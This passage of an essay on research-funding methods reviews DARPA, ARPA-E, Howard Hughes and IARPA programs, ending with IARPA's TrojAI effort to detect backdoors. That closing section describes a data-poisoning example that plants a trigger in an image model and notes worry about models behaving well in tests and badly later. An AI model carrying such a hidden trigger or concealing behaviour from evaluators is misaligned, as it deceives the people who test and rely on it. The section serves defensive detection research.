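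Milestones can change. Windham reports that some directors have refused to judge projects by their original milestones, which were sometimes unrealistic, while others have required managers to get formal approval for any change. Changing a milestone makes sense if it turns out to measure the wrong thing, but a manager could also change one to rescue a favourite team. DARPA's main protection against this is office directors who know the subject well enough to object.

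### Liberty Lifter and other endings

DARPA's Liberty Lifter program is an example of how the agency ends programs. The program aimed to build a very large, cheap seaplane that could fly just above the waves, where the water gives a wing extra lift. According to Janes, a defence publication, DARPA wanted it to carry six standard cargo containers for 6,500 nautical miles and to cope with waves up to 13 feet.

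On 1 February 2023 DARPA chose two companies, General Atomics and Boeing's Aurora Flight Sciences, to develop competing aircraft designs. The contract allowed 18 months to take both designs to a preliminary review, and three more months for presentations and planning how to manufacture the aircraft, according to Rosenberg's *DARPA selects General Atomics and Aurora Flight Sciences*. This began a *down-selection*, in which a funder starts several teams on one problem and keeps only the best.

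DARPA did not wait 18 months to change its Liberty Lifter seaplane program. It restructured the program in late 2023 to tackle the technical risks sooner, and in early 2024 it dropped General Atomics and kept Aurora, according to Military Times' *DARPA ends cargo seaplane program, eyes new uses for tech* (2025). Roberts and Weitzman's advice to start with the work that removes the most uncertainty per dollar would support that kind of change. Aurora was to build a demonstration aircraft by 2027. In February 2025, the remaining team was still in phase 1C, maturing the design, according to DARPA's *Liberty Lifter*.

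DARPA ended the Liberty Lifter seaplane program in June 2025, and the press reported the cancellation in July. DevX's *DARPA Cancels $98 Million Liberty Lifter Seaplane Project* puts the program at $98 million, though that may be a planned budget rather than the amount DARPA spent.

Accounts of why DARPA ended Liberty Lifter differ. Christopher Kent, the program's manager, said the agency had learned that it could build a flying boat able to take off and land in high seas, and that "the physics make sense". Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director, told an industry conference that the manufacturing and other parts had turned out to be harder than expected, Aerospace America reported. Wall and Anselmo (2025), in *First Take, July 14, 2025*, wrote that DARPA had decided the demonstrator was not cost-effective or feasible. The Aviationist's *Liberty Lifter Ekranoplan Transport Program Scrapped by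 DARPA* (2025) reported that the design was feasible, but that someone still had to reconcile the rules for aircraft with those for ships.

These accounts could all be partly right, since an aircraft can be physically sound and still cost too much to build. DARPA stopped before paying for a full-scale aircraft, which would surely have cost far more than the designs. According to the theory, the right to stop is worth most at that point. But outsiders can't tell from these statements whether Aurora missed a target or met its targets on a project that no longer looked worthwhile.

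A program can also end for economic reasons. DARPA started DRACO, a nuclear-powered rocket program, in 2020 with $10 million, and gave first-phase contracts to General Atomics, Blue Origin and Lockheed Martin in 2021. NASA joined in 2023. NEI Magazine, which covers the nuclear industry, reports that DARPA later cancelled the program because of its economics.

DARPA's stealth program ended with a handover to the Air Force. DARPA began with small studies at three aircraft companies, followed by three larger study contracts. It didn't choose Lockheed, which it didn't think of as a maker of tactical aircraft, but Lockheed asked to join without payment and Heilmeier agreed. By the summer of 1975, only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. Lockheed alone won the second phase in 1976, and its test aircraft, Have Blue, flew successfully in 1977. The Air Force then took over development and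 received its first F-117A stealth aircraft in 1981. The program might have failed if Heilmeier had kept the competition closed to Lockheed.

### How managers fail

Ranka says DARPA doesn't count it as a failure when a problem proves too hard to solve. A manager fails by misunderstanding the problem, choosing poor goals and measures, or ignoring risks that could have been reduced. This definition makes it safer to attempt hard problems, but it also leaves room for excuses, because after a program collapses it is hard to tell whether the problem was too hard or the manager misjudged it.

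Elliott says he spent $10–12 million over four years on hand-built software that extracted causes and effects from text. When large language models arrived, he replaced the software with one he had trained further for the task, and on the first attempt it worked as well or better. He thinks the plan was reasonable when he pitched it, but he hadn't foreseen how fast the field would move. Milestones wouldn't necessarily have warned him, because a team can meet every one while researchers elsewhere make its work unnecessary.

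He also took on too much. He had about eight programs and fourteen hand-overs to users at once, and things were missed even with a good support team. He blames this partly on DARPA's limit on how long managers can stay, because managers who know they must leave start planning the next program as soon as they have won approval for the last. Gill Pratt, who ran DARPA's robotics work, had about $50 million a year for six years and used it for programs in robotics, computer vision and brain-like computing.

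Jackel's predecessor warned him of another danger, that people who wanted his money would treat him like a king. Jackel found that they never contradicted him, and that a manager in this position can easily overrate his own ability. A funder that relies on one person's judgement should take this seriously, because the people best placed to correct the manager are often the ones asking for money.

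Because managers serve limited terms, one who is reluctant to end a favourite project is soon replaced by someone without that attachment. But the new manager's lack of attachment can also harm good programs. Richardson (2001) found in *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, a Potomac Institute study, that high turnover among managers made it harder to get products into use. Companies in an earlier DARPA program complained that the new manager cared more about starting his own program than finishing theirs. Limited tenure therefore probably means that fewer bad programs drag on and more good ones end too soon. The former managers' accounts don't show which effect is larger.

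### Do managers choose good teams?

Managers come from the fields they fund, so they often know the bidders. This may help them choose better, or it may lead them to favour their friends. In *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation*, Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy (2025) tried to find out which, using records of DARPA's payments from 2012 to 2019 obtained through freedom of information requests. They had 8,139 observations, each covering one organisation on one project under one manager in one year. They called an organisation connected if a manager had worked or studied there.

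Connected organisations made up 37% of the sample and received 28% more money a year than others, after adjustment for the year, the manager and the type of research. They also later applied for more patents, and other patents cited theirs more often. The size of the gap depends heavily on the method. In the simplest comparison, connected organisations had around twice as many patents. When the researchers counted only patents relevant to the project and looked at managers with industry experience, connected organisations had 6–11% more patents and 25–35% more citations.

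Organisations connected to a manager did better than others, which suggests that managers were not only favouring friends. The advantage stayed about the same after Ebrahimi and colleagues adjusted for earlier patents, citations and DARPA funding, which suggests that managers were not only picking organisations with strong records either. When an organisation gained a connection while one of its projects was already running, that project did no better than average. They conclude that managers have useful private knowledge about which organisations suit which project. The advantage was clearest among private companies, which publish less about themselves. It was absent among the 20 organisations that received the most money, which together took about half of DARPA's funds.

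The results fit that conclusion but can't establish it. Connected organisations received more money, which would produce more patents even if the managers had no special insight, and the main equations for patents don't hold grant size constant. A manager may also design a program around a former employer's strengths, or give former colleagues more help. Organisations also count as connected if the link was to the manager of one of their earlier grants, so some "connected" teams may have been chosen by a manager who had never worked with them. The payment records cover only organisations DARPA funded, so they can't show whether the rejected ones would have done better.

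Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved factors may affect both selection and performance, and that secrecy may hide some patents. Because patents are a weak measure of military research, they also counted later defence contracts. Connected organisations won 11–26% more of these contracts in the project's industry, but the contracts were not reliably larger after adjusting for past performance. The paper is a preliminary draft from September 2025, and no later version seems to be public. It is decent evidence against connections mainly leading to waste, and weaker evidence that managers can spot good research.

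### How many programs succeed?

DARPA's fame rests on the internet, stealth aircraft and a few other successes, which is a poor basis for judging its methods. Cheney and Van Atta admit that their nine cases are also skewed toward successes, because they chose programs with plenty of available information and DARPA, like most organisations, publicises its successes more than its failures. Several interviewees also thought their own program was not typical.

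Richardson's study avoids the bias by starting with all 18 new initiatives that he identified for 1991, including those that failed. Twelve of them (67%) put a product into military equipment or a major development program. Nine of the 18 may have carried less risk, because they were either consortia with industry or programs whose main purpose was to get a product into use. Among the other nine, the rate was 56%. For comparison, Richardson would have expected 18–25% in commercial product development.

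That is a strong reply to the charge of survivorship bias, but it has limits. DARPA paid for the study, a single year is a small sample, and the 1991 products had less impact than the average DARPA product of the 1990s. The success rate may also be high because the researchers looked harder at that year. Their earlier list of the decade's products had included only half of the 1991 products they eventually found, so DARPA may have lost track of many other successes.

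Other estimates are much lower. Ranka says that five or ten programs in a hundred meet their goals and reach users. Winchell said in 2025 that about 70% miss their targets. The three figures measure different things, because a program can miss its targets and still produce a component that the Army buys. Richardson counted any such product, Winchell counted only targets, and Ranka required both. A funder comparing its record with DARPA's should first decide which definition of success to use.

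### The buyer and the outside teams

Another objection is that DARPA's methods work because DARPA belongs to an organisation that can buy the results. Elliott calls the military a built-in customer with very deep pockets. The objection applies to Richardson's figures too, because he counted only products that reached the military. About 60% of the 1990s products went directly to the military's purchasing organisations, 30% went through industry first, and 10% went through military laboratories.

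Still, the customer often needs persuading. The Air Force doubted that a stealth strike aircraft would be worth the loss of performance, and Heilmeier refused to go ahead without its support. A senior Defense Department official and the Air Force's chief of staff then agreed that the Air Force would back the program, provided the money didn't come from its existing projects, such as the F-16 fighter. DARPA had allies in its own department who could negotiate with the chief of staff, but a private foundation has nobody in that position.

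DARPA also depends on outside teams that can do the work. In its lessons from 2025, Speculative Technologies (Spectech), a non-profit that runs ambitious research programs, called working exclusively with outside teams "severely limiting", a conclusion it had also reached a year earlier. This is one organisation's experience, and much of its work is in materials and manufacturing, where a team may need equipment that no contractor has. But a research manager in any field can have a good idea and find that nobody able to carry it out wants the contract.

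Richardson defends DARPA's lack of laboratories, arguing that a funder without its own has less reason to prefer its own inventions and can take the best technology from anywhere. Windham adds that it leaves the agency free to change subjects. When DARPA dropped General Atomics from Liberty Lifter, it ended a contract with a large company that had other business. But a funder that hires its own researchers, or pays for a small organisation's entire staff, can't stop a project without putting people out of work.

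## Does it work to let one manager pick and stop projects?

DARPA doesn't use peer review, so researchers can't compare its managers' choices with those reviewers would have made. They can at ARPA-E, the US Energy Department's agency for high-risk research, which Congress modelled on DARPA and first funded in 2009. ARPA-E asks outside experts to score every full proposal, but its program directors (its term for program managers) can overrule them.

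ARPA-E is about a tenth of DARPA's size. It had about 15 directors and a budget of about $280 million a year, according to *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Applicants usually send a short concept paper first. Through 2015, the agency encouraged 19% of these applicants to write a full proposal and selected 24% of the full proposals, so about one idea in twenty got through both stages.

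About three reviewers score each full proposal from 1 to 5 on its likely impact, its technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. Applicants can reply to the reviewers' comments. The program director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

### Overruling the reviewers

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses ARPA-E's internal records to examine how often directors overruled reviewers and what resulted. It covers 1,216 proposals from 2009–2015, of which directors selected 31%. It excludes the agency's open calls because several directors made those choices together.

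For each program, Goldstein and Kearney worked out which proposals a strict ranking by mean score would have funded. The battery program BEEST, for example, received 74 proposals and funded nine, so its cutoff was the ninth-highest mean score. They call a funded proposal "promoted" if it scored below the cutoff.

By the end of 2015, ARPA-E had completed 165 of these projects, at a cost of $393 million. Directors had promoted 55% of them. That figure would have been zero if directors had followed the scores exactly, and about 69%, the share of full proposals that the agency rejected, if they had ignored the scores. So the directors paid some attention to the reviewers. An extra point in the mean score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 under strict ranking.

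The cutoff is a rough stand-in for peer review. Members of a real panel often discuss proposals and change their minds, while the ranking averages a few scores. Reviewers also gave those scores before the applicants replied, so some directors may have overruled a reviewer because the applicant had answered the objection. However, Goldstein and Kearney also tried a cutoff based on each program's budget. It was higher in nearly every program, which would make the promoted share larger.

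Directors favoured proposals with a *champion*, a reviewer who rates a proposal very highly whatever the others think. When Goldstein and Kearney put the highest and lowest scores into the same equation, an extra point in the highest score raised the chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while an extra point in the lowest score made no detectable difference. For example, a proposal with scores ranging from 1 to 5 was about as likely to be funded as one with scores ranging from 3 to 5.

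Some directors said in interviews that they ignored the scores and read the comments. Goldstein and Kearney tested whether any of fifteen words in the comments predicted selection, and only "creative" did after they adjusted for the mean score. That may be chance, since they tested so many words and only 2% of reviews used "creative". Directors also wanted a mix of approaches within a program. For example, the battery program BEEST funded new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. Directors can judge which proposals would fail together because they see all of them, while a reviewer sees only a few.

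### What the promoted projects produced

Of the 165 projects, 45% produced a publication, 42% a patent application, and 32% some sign of market interest, such as private investment or a new company. Goldstein and Kearney compared promoted projects with others in the same program, adjusting for organisation type and award size, and found no significant difference on any of these measures.

With only 165 projects, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Promoted projects were an estimated 3 percentage points more likely to lead to a patent application, but the margin of error runs from about 20 points less likely to 25 points more likely. Projects with a low minimum score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, so the harsh reviewers whom directors ignored may sometimes have been right. But this was one of only two results in fifteen comparisons that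 passed Goldstein and Kearney's loosest significance threshold, and chance alone would produce about that many.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the records contain no results for rejected proposals. When a director promotes a low-scoring proposal, a higher-scoring one loses its place, so judging the decision requires knowing what the rejected project would have achieved. If the rejected projects would have done twice as well as everything ARPA-E funded, the directors' choices would have been a serious mistake, but Goldstein and Kearney's comparison would look the same.

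Publications, patents and investment are also poor measures of whether ARPA-E is achieving its goal of transforming the American energy system. An established line of research can produce papers quickly without changing that system. Investors may put money into a company partly because a government agency has already backed it. And if a few large successes make up most of the value, the average output of 165 young projects is weak evidence of whether directors picked those successes. The oldest project had started only about six years before the study ended, and Goldstein and Kearney expect the agency's real effects to take decades.

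The second National Academies assessment, published in August 2026, covered a longer record. Hiar (2026), in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*, reports its totals as more than $4.2 billion for over 1,700 projects, which led to at least 173 companies. Those companies have raised another $15.2 billion from private equity investors. Grist, a climate news site, reports that for about 40% of grants, other companies tried to copy a technology once the grantee had shown that it could work.

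The committee also compared companies that won awards with rejected applicants. The winners later had more patents and follow-on funding, according to the Academies' news release, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026). Rejected applicants make a better comparison group than anyone has for DARPA. But the winners may have done better because directors chose well, because the money helped, or because the award impressed investors. They might have outperformed the rejected applicants even if ARPA-E had just funded the highest-scoring proposals. The result is good evidence that the agency is useful, but it doesn't show that discretion is better than peer review.

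The committee thought program directors' discretion was central to ARPA-E's success, but it was concerned about who was exercising it. Over time, the agency has hired more late-career people and more from the national laboratories, and fewer whose experience was only in industry. Most program directors have never worked in a start-up. The committee recommended recruiting from a wider range of careers and rewarding directors for taking risks. When one person has this much power, hiring is a funder's most important decision, and an agency can become more cautious through its hiring without changing its rules.

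### Stopping, shrinking and extending projects

ARPA-E directors also decide what happens to a project after it starts. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) studied these decisions in their earlier paper, *Know when to fold 'em*. A director can abandon a project, cut or expand its budget, or shorten or extend its timeline. Directors made such changes often, especially to timelines.

Directors seldom ended a project early. The 2017 committee counted 25 early terminations among 440 projects, or about 6%. It described all 440 as completed, but elsewhere in the chapter it counted only 234 completed by the end of 2015. If all 25 came from those 234, the share was nearer 11%. On average, directors added $0.2 million to an award of about $2.3 million and half a year to a project planned for two or three years. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that increases were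 more common than cuts for both budgets and timelines.

Each quarter the team reports its results and the director rates the project green, yellow or red. Red means the team has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover. 7% of quarterly ratings were red, but 39% of projects were rated red at least once, several times the share that directors terminated. A red project had a 66% chance of still being red in the next quarter and a 5% chance of being green. All but three of the projects that directors terminated were red at the end.

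ARPA-E has no rule that a certain number of red quarters ends a project. When a team misses a milestone, the director tries to find out why, and may then lower the target, move the date or drop the milestone. If a team meets its milestones easily, the director may make the later ones harder. Directors added or deleted a milestone in at least 45% of projects, and the share with any change is higher because the agency's database doesn't record changes to existing targets. It also doesn't systematically record the reasons for changes, so the committee couldn't tell how often directors changed a milestone because they had learned something and how often they did it to save a project they liked.

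Goldstein and Kearney found that directors reacted more strongly to poor performance than to strong performance. They see this as a way of limiting the risk of funding controversial proposals, which is the usual benefit of paying in stages. But an agency that hopes for a few very large successes has at least as much to gain from spotting one early and giving it more money, and the directors seem to have been less responsive to strong performance.

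Projects with a cut budget or a shortened timeline were less likely to produce short-term outputs than projects that ended up a similar size. For example, a project cut from three years to 18 months typically had less to show than one planned for 18 months. The director may have been right that the shortened project was weak, or its team may have planned to write papers and file patents in the third year. We can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right, but if it's the second, funders who judge a stopped project by its publications could underestimate it.

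ARPA-E's records also offer some evidence on whether short tenure harms projects, which the accounts of former DARPA managers leave open. Directors serve three-year terms, and 70% of projects had at least one change of director. After adjusting for the type of organisation and the size and length of the award, the committee's consultants found no link between a change of director and either early termination or finishing on green or red. New directors don't seem to have been much harsher or kinder than the people they replaced.

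Those consultants were Goldstein and Kearney. Their study of selection came out of the same work for the Academies, and two members of the 2017 committee, Pierre Azoulay and Erica Fuchs, wrote the 2018 paper with them. Kearney has also invested with a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies. Nothing suggests that these ties distorted the results, but the evidence on ARPA-E's early years comes from one set of records and largely one group of people.

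### The case for patience

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant but advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it instead, had strong evidence that it worked within four years, and in 2007 shared a Nobel Prize for it. He later wrote that if he had not had good data in time, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly.

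A quarterly review would have quickly shown that Capecchi had set aside the two projects NIH wanted. A director might have stopped him, or might have been the one person who agreed with him. His story isn't enough to show which system is better, because we are less likely to hear about scientists who took similar gambles and lost.

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) studied 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, appointed as investigators between 1993 and 1995. The institute typically funds people for five years at a time, usually renews the appointment at least once, and lets them change direction when they like. Its first review is lenient, and scientists whose appointments end get two more years of funding while they look for other money. By contrast, a standard NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a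 project with defined results, and was hard to renew after a failure.

The institute picks people who are already doing very well, so comparing them with NIH grantees in general would have been unfair. The researchers drew their comparison group from 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mostly on NIH grants. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the Howard Hughes investigators in NIH funding, influential papers, career stage and type of laboratory.

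The investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. Their topics became more novel after their appointment, and a wider range of journals cited them. When they did apply to NIH, reviewers gave their proposals worse scores than the comparison group's, as one would expect if reviewers dislike unusual ideas.

The investigators also had 35% more flops, which the researchers define as papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. The researchers take this as a sign that the investigators took more risks. But the investigators published 39% more papers, so the proportion of flops was about the same in both groups. The change in their topics is better evidence of risk-taking.

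Patience may not explain the difference. Howard Hughes investigators also had bigger budgets, more prestige and perhaps better students. The institute did not choose them at random, and the researchers had no data on the runners-up. They adjusted for what they could observe, but a selection panel that looks closely at each candidate's plans may well see promise that doesn't show up in past papers and grants.

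Manso's work also gives a theoretical argument for patience. The earlier calculations about pilots assumed that a project would be the same whether or not the funder could stop it, so the right to stop had no downside. But a team that knows it may lose its funding will choose its work accordingly.

Suppose a team can choose between two methods. The familiar one has a 90% chance of passing a one-year milestone and is worth 10 to the funder. The new one has a 30% chance of passing but is worth 25 on average if the team can run it for three years. If the milestone decides whether people keep their jobs, they will probably choose the familiar method, and the funder will get at most 10. If the funder promises three years of money, they can choose the new method without risking their jobs at the milestone. The funder is then better off giving up its right to stop the project early. It also has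 to keep the promise when the first year goes badly, even if stopping would then make sense, because otherwise the next team won't believe it.

### When to wait and when to stop

Nobody has directly compared the ARPA-E and Howard Hughes approaches. The Howard Hughes study used NIH-funded researchers as its comparison, and NIH doesn't manage projects the way ARPA-E does, so the study shows at most that patient funding works better than short grants with strict renewal. The two approaches are also more similar than they sound. The Howard Hughes institute does end appointments, and performance matters much more in its second review than in its first. ARPA-E ended about one project in ten or fewer and usually gave the rest extra time. The main differences are how soon a team can lose its funding after a bad result, and whether the researcher or the funder decides on a change of direction.

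Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that at ARPA agencies the program director does most of the exploring, by choosing an unusual goal, backing several approaches to it, and accepting that some will fail. A team working on one of those approaches doesn't need much freedom, and if it fails, the director loses only that approach. A Howard Hughes investigator is supposed to find the goal as well as the approach, so milestones set at the start could tie the scientist to the wrong question.

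Stopping projects early also depends on having early results that predict later ones. An ARPA-E program on electricity storage asked for designs that could plausibly cost $100 per kilowatt-hour, and a director could see each quarter whether a team was getting closer to that figure. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues say the ARPA model suits fields where a mission can be divided into measurable goals like this. They say the BRAIN Initiative, an NIH effort to understand the human brain, is probably a bad fit because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain. Much alignment research also lacks a way to measure progress.

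They also suspect that the parts of the ARPA model work best together, though they note that nobody has tested this. If they are right, a funder that lets one person choose controversial projects but never reviews those projects would be taking on the risk of that person's discretion without a way to limit it.

A funder can treat different kinds of projects differently. It can promise an exploratory team two or three years without a performance test and then review the work strictly, and set quarterly milestones for teams that are building something to a specification. In both cases, paying salaries for some months after a project is stopped makes it easier for the team to take risks and for the grantmaker to end the project.

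### The cancellations of 2025

On 2 October 2025 the US Energy Department announced it was cancelling 321 awards from its science and energy innovation offices, worth $8 billion. *Unpacking DOE's October Award Cancellations* (2025), by the energy policy organisation EFI Foundation, found that five projects accounted for nearly half of the money. More than half of the awards were already due to end in 2025.

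The energy secretary, Chris Wright, gave reasons that sound like the usual ones for stopping a project. According to C3 News Magazine, he argued that the projects had missed milestones, would not be economically viable and would lose taxpayers' money. In November 2025, the city of Saint Paul, the Environmental Defense Fund and several other organisations sued. They argued that the department had denied them equal protection of the law and used its power to punish speech, according to the EFI Foundation's *What's Next for Canceled DOE Funds* (2025).

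When a funder stops a project on merit, there should be a record of the reasons. At ARPA-E, a director who ended a project in its second year could normally point to a milestone the team had agreed to, a dated report showing that the team had missed it, and a series of yellow and red ratings. An outsider who sees only a public statement about missed milestones can't tell whether such a record exists. A funder that wants others to trust its decisions should therefore write down its reasons while a project is running.

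ARPA-E's budget could fall to zero in any year, so it protects its projects by committing their full cost at the start, often for three years. But $5.8 billion of the money the department cancelled in October had already been committed by contract, so such commitments protect a team only if the government honours them.

The cancellations affected some work that ARPA-E had helped to start. The agency supported Form Energy, which makes iron-air batteries that store electricity for several days, and Grist counts the company among ARPA-E's successes. *One Year of Trump Administration and Congressional Attacks on Clean Energy Jobs* (2026), by the campaign group BlueGreen Alliance, highlights a demonstration of multi-day iron-air batteries in its discussion of the cancellations. Someone looking only at such a project's final status could mistake it for a technical failure.

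Stopping projects on merit is supposed to teach other researchers something and free money for better projects. Even ARPA-E has been weak at sharing lessons. Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks* reported that the Academies' committee recommended in 2017 that ARPA-E compile lessons from all its projects, including terminated ones. In 2026 the new committee was still asking it to share more about projects that had missed their milestones. As for freeing money, Granted AI, a commercial blog and a weak source, reported that the department had formally released the funds of only 30 of its terminated projects, fewer than 4%.

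## How does IARPA use measured targets to cut teams?

IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, began work in 2007 and funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones* (Bonvillian, 2018) describes it as a smaller version of DARPA that focuses on computing and information. Its program managers also serve for only a few years.

IARPA publishes numerical targets in its call for proposals. It then has people outside the funded teams test each team's work, and it can drop teams at the end of each phase. At DARPA, by contrast, the program manager and the office director judge the teams themselves, and at ARPA-E a director can lower a target that a team has missed.

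### The ACE tournament

IARPA's best-known program tried to improve forecasts of world events. Its call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), offered teams one year of funding and up to three more. Earlier research had found that a plain average of many people's independent forecasts usually beats a single expert and is hard to improve on, so IARPA used one as its benchmark. It planned to recruit a control group, average the members' forecasts, weighting everyone equally, and require each team to beat that average by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second, 50% in the third and more than 50% in the fourth.

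Every team would forecast the same questions, about 100 a year, such as whether a certain country would default on its debt. The control group would answer them too, so a team could not look good just because the year's questions were easy.

IARPA measured accuracy on these questions with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A team that gives the governing party a 70% chance of winning an election scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the party wins and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it loses. A team that always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, IARPA used the original version of the score, which also adds the squared difference for the "no" answer. That doubles every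 score on a yes-or-no question but doesn't change the percentage differences between scores.

The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%.

Teams could update their forecasts every day, and IARPA averaged the score over the whole time a question was open. Suppose a question is open for 100 days, the event happens, and the control group's average forecast stays at 60% throughout. The control group scores 0.16. A team that forecasts 60% for 50 days and 90% for the next 50 scores 0.085, which is 47% better. That would meet the second year's target and just miss the third's.

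IARPA changed the rules before it chose any teams. Six weeks before the call, Matheny presented a draft to possible applicants (*Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, 2010). In the draft, the target reached 65% in the fourth year, and teams chose their own questions in the first year. In the final call, IARPA lowered the later targets but set the questions itself from the third month. It is much better to adjust a target at this stage than after results start to arrive, when everybody knows which team a change would help.

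IARPA had full discretion over whether to fund a team for another year, and its decision depended on its budget and priorities as well as the targets. But it warned that it would not keep teams offering "only minor enhancements" to existing methods.

### How large was the winner's lead?

IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* lists the lead organisations of the five teams as George Mason University, the University of California, Berkeley, and three contractors, Applied Research Associates, Draper Laboratory and Jacobs. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the Berkeley team, which was called the Good Judgment Project and later moved to the University of Pennsylvania.

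Their project won easily, but accounts of the margin use different baselines. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best method was 60% better than the simple average of a control group and 40% better than the other teams. It describes the control group as forecasters whom the project randomly assigned to work alone without training. Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting* also gives 60%, for the first year, but measured against the government's benchmark, for which IARPA hired a consulting firm to run the control group. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, puts the lead over the benchmark at about 70%.

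Another claim is that the project's best forecasters were 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. A commenter in the forum discussion *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?* traced this claim to a leak and thought it probably covered a single season. It is a different comparison from the others and much weaker evidence.

The project exceeded IARPA's fourth-year target of just over 50%, according to every account of the control groups. In a talk published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that his team had passed that target in the first year and that the other teams had not.

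The rivals' results are less clear. If the 60% and 40% figures are on the same scale, the other teams were about a third better than the control group. They would have passed the first year's target and come close to the second's. But according to the government case study, the winner improved more than the other four teams combined. If that means adding up their percentages, the four averaged less than 18% each, and at least some of them missed the first year's target.

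IARPA kept all five teams for a second year. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA then stopped funding every group except the Good Judgment Project, which continued for two more years against control groups. The government case study doesn't mention the cuts. Without the rivals' yearly scores, outsiders can't tell whether the dropped teams had missed the 35% target or had met it but scored worse than the Good Judgment Project.

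For a funder, those would be different kinds of kill decision. A team that misses its target has fallen short of what IARPA asked for. A team that meets its target and still loses its funding has done what it promised, but someone else has made its method less valuable. IARPA had good reason to cut such a team because it needed only one good way of combining forecasts, which made the methods substitutes in the sense of the earlier calculations.

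### What the project's experiments found

The Good Judgment Project also learned why its methods worked by running randomised experiments on its own forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues found that training people to avoid common errors of judgement (in a one-hour online class, according to the case study) improved accuracy by about 10%. Forecasters who worked in teams, or who traded in a prediction market (where people buy and sell bets on an event), were also about 10% more accurate than those who worked alone.

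The largest gain came from the way the project combined forecasts. Its algorithms gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the average further from 50%. Together, these steps added another 35% to the accuracy of a plain average. The second step helps because each forecaster usually knows only part of the evidence, which makes the group's average too cautious. But raising a forecast from 70% to 90% cuts its squared error from 0.09 to 0.01 if the event happens, and increases it from 0.49 to 0.81 if it doesn't. That change improves accuracy on average only if events that the group puts at 70% happen more than 80% of the time.

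Each year the project also put its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. In the second year it had five such teams of 12 people. Their averaged forecasts beat IARPA's fourth-year target and every other team in the tournament. Some experts had predicted that the superforecasters would fall back towards the average, as people chosen for high scores usually do when luck has helped them, but they didn't.

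That result suggests the scores measured real skill, but it doesn't show how much the elite teams contributed. The project chose members for their forecasting records, gave them a flattering title and let them work with other excellent forecasters, all at the same time. Any boost from the title or from working together could have hidden some regression toward the average. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged this and planned experiments to separate the effects.

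A funder can trust a top score more when it rests on many tests. The superforecasters earned their scores on about a hundred questions with known answers. At ARPA-E, a proposal's score rests on the opinions of about three reviewers, so a grantmaker who singles out the top 2% of proposals should expect much more disappointment.

The tournament's results also depended on how well teams recruited and kept volunteers, which had little to do with their forecasting methods. Four of the five teams had trouble finding and keeping enough volunteers, since the work took about an hour a week. The Good Judgment Project recruited well, and many of its volunteers spent dozens of hours a week on it for a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards. Tetlock and colleagues attribute roughly a tenth of their forecasters' advantage over the other teams' forecasters to better recruitment and retention. A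 team with a better algorithm but fewer loyal volunteers might therefore have lost.

The losing teams made useful discoveries too. One group found a way to tell which members of a crowd were contributing and which were free-riding, and others showed that it helps to correct people's over- or underconfidence before combining their forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues, who won, warn against assuming that the winner of such a contest adds the most to scientific knowledge.

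### TrojAI and the search for hidden backdoors

IARPA used targets differently in TrojAI, a program much closer to AI safety. A *trojan*, or backdoor, is a hidden flaw that makes an AI model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. In an example from the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), someone adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to a model's training data and labels them "speed limit". A self-driving car that uses the model could then drive through a stop sign that has a yellow sticky note on it. Alignment researchers worry about a similar problem, in which a model behaves well in tests and badly later.

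The Army office, which issued the call with IARPA, told applicants that the funded teams would not compete with one another. The teams were to share their code, hold weekly calls and move through the stages together. The targets therefore determined when all the teams moved on to a harder problem, not which teams stayed.

The target at each stage was a *log score* halfway between guessing and perfect detection. The log score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. If half the test models have trojans, a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.693 and a perfect one scores 0, so the target was 0.347. A detector that always gave the correct answer a probability of 71% would reach it. In the first stage, teams would get 1,000 labeled example models, and their software would then have 24 hours to judge 100 unseen models.

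The program started in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022 to cover removing trojans as well as detecting them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, ran the teams' software on its own offline machines and published the results on a leaderboard. IARPA's *TrojAI* (2024) lists three more testing partners and four funded teams, led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International.

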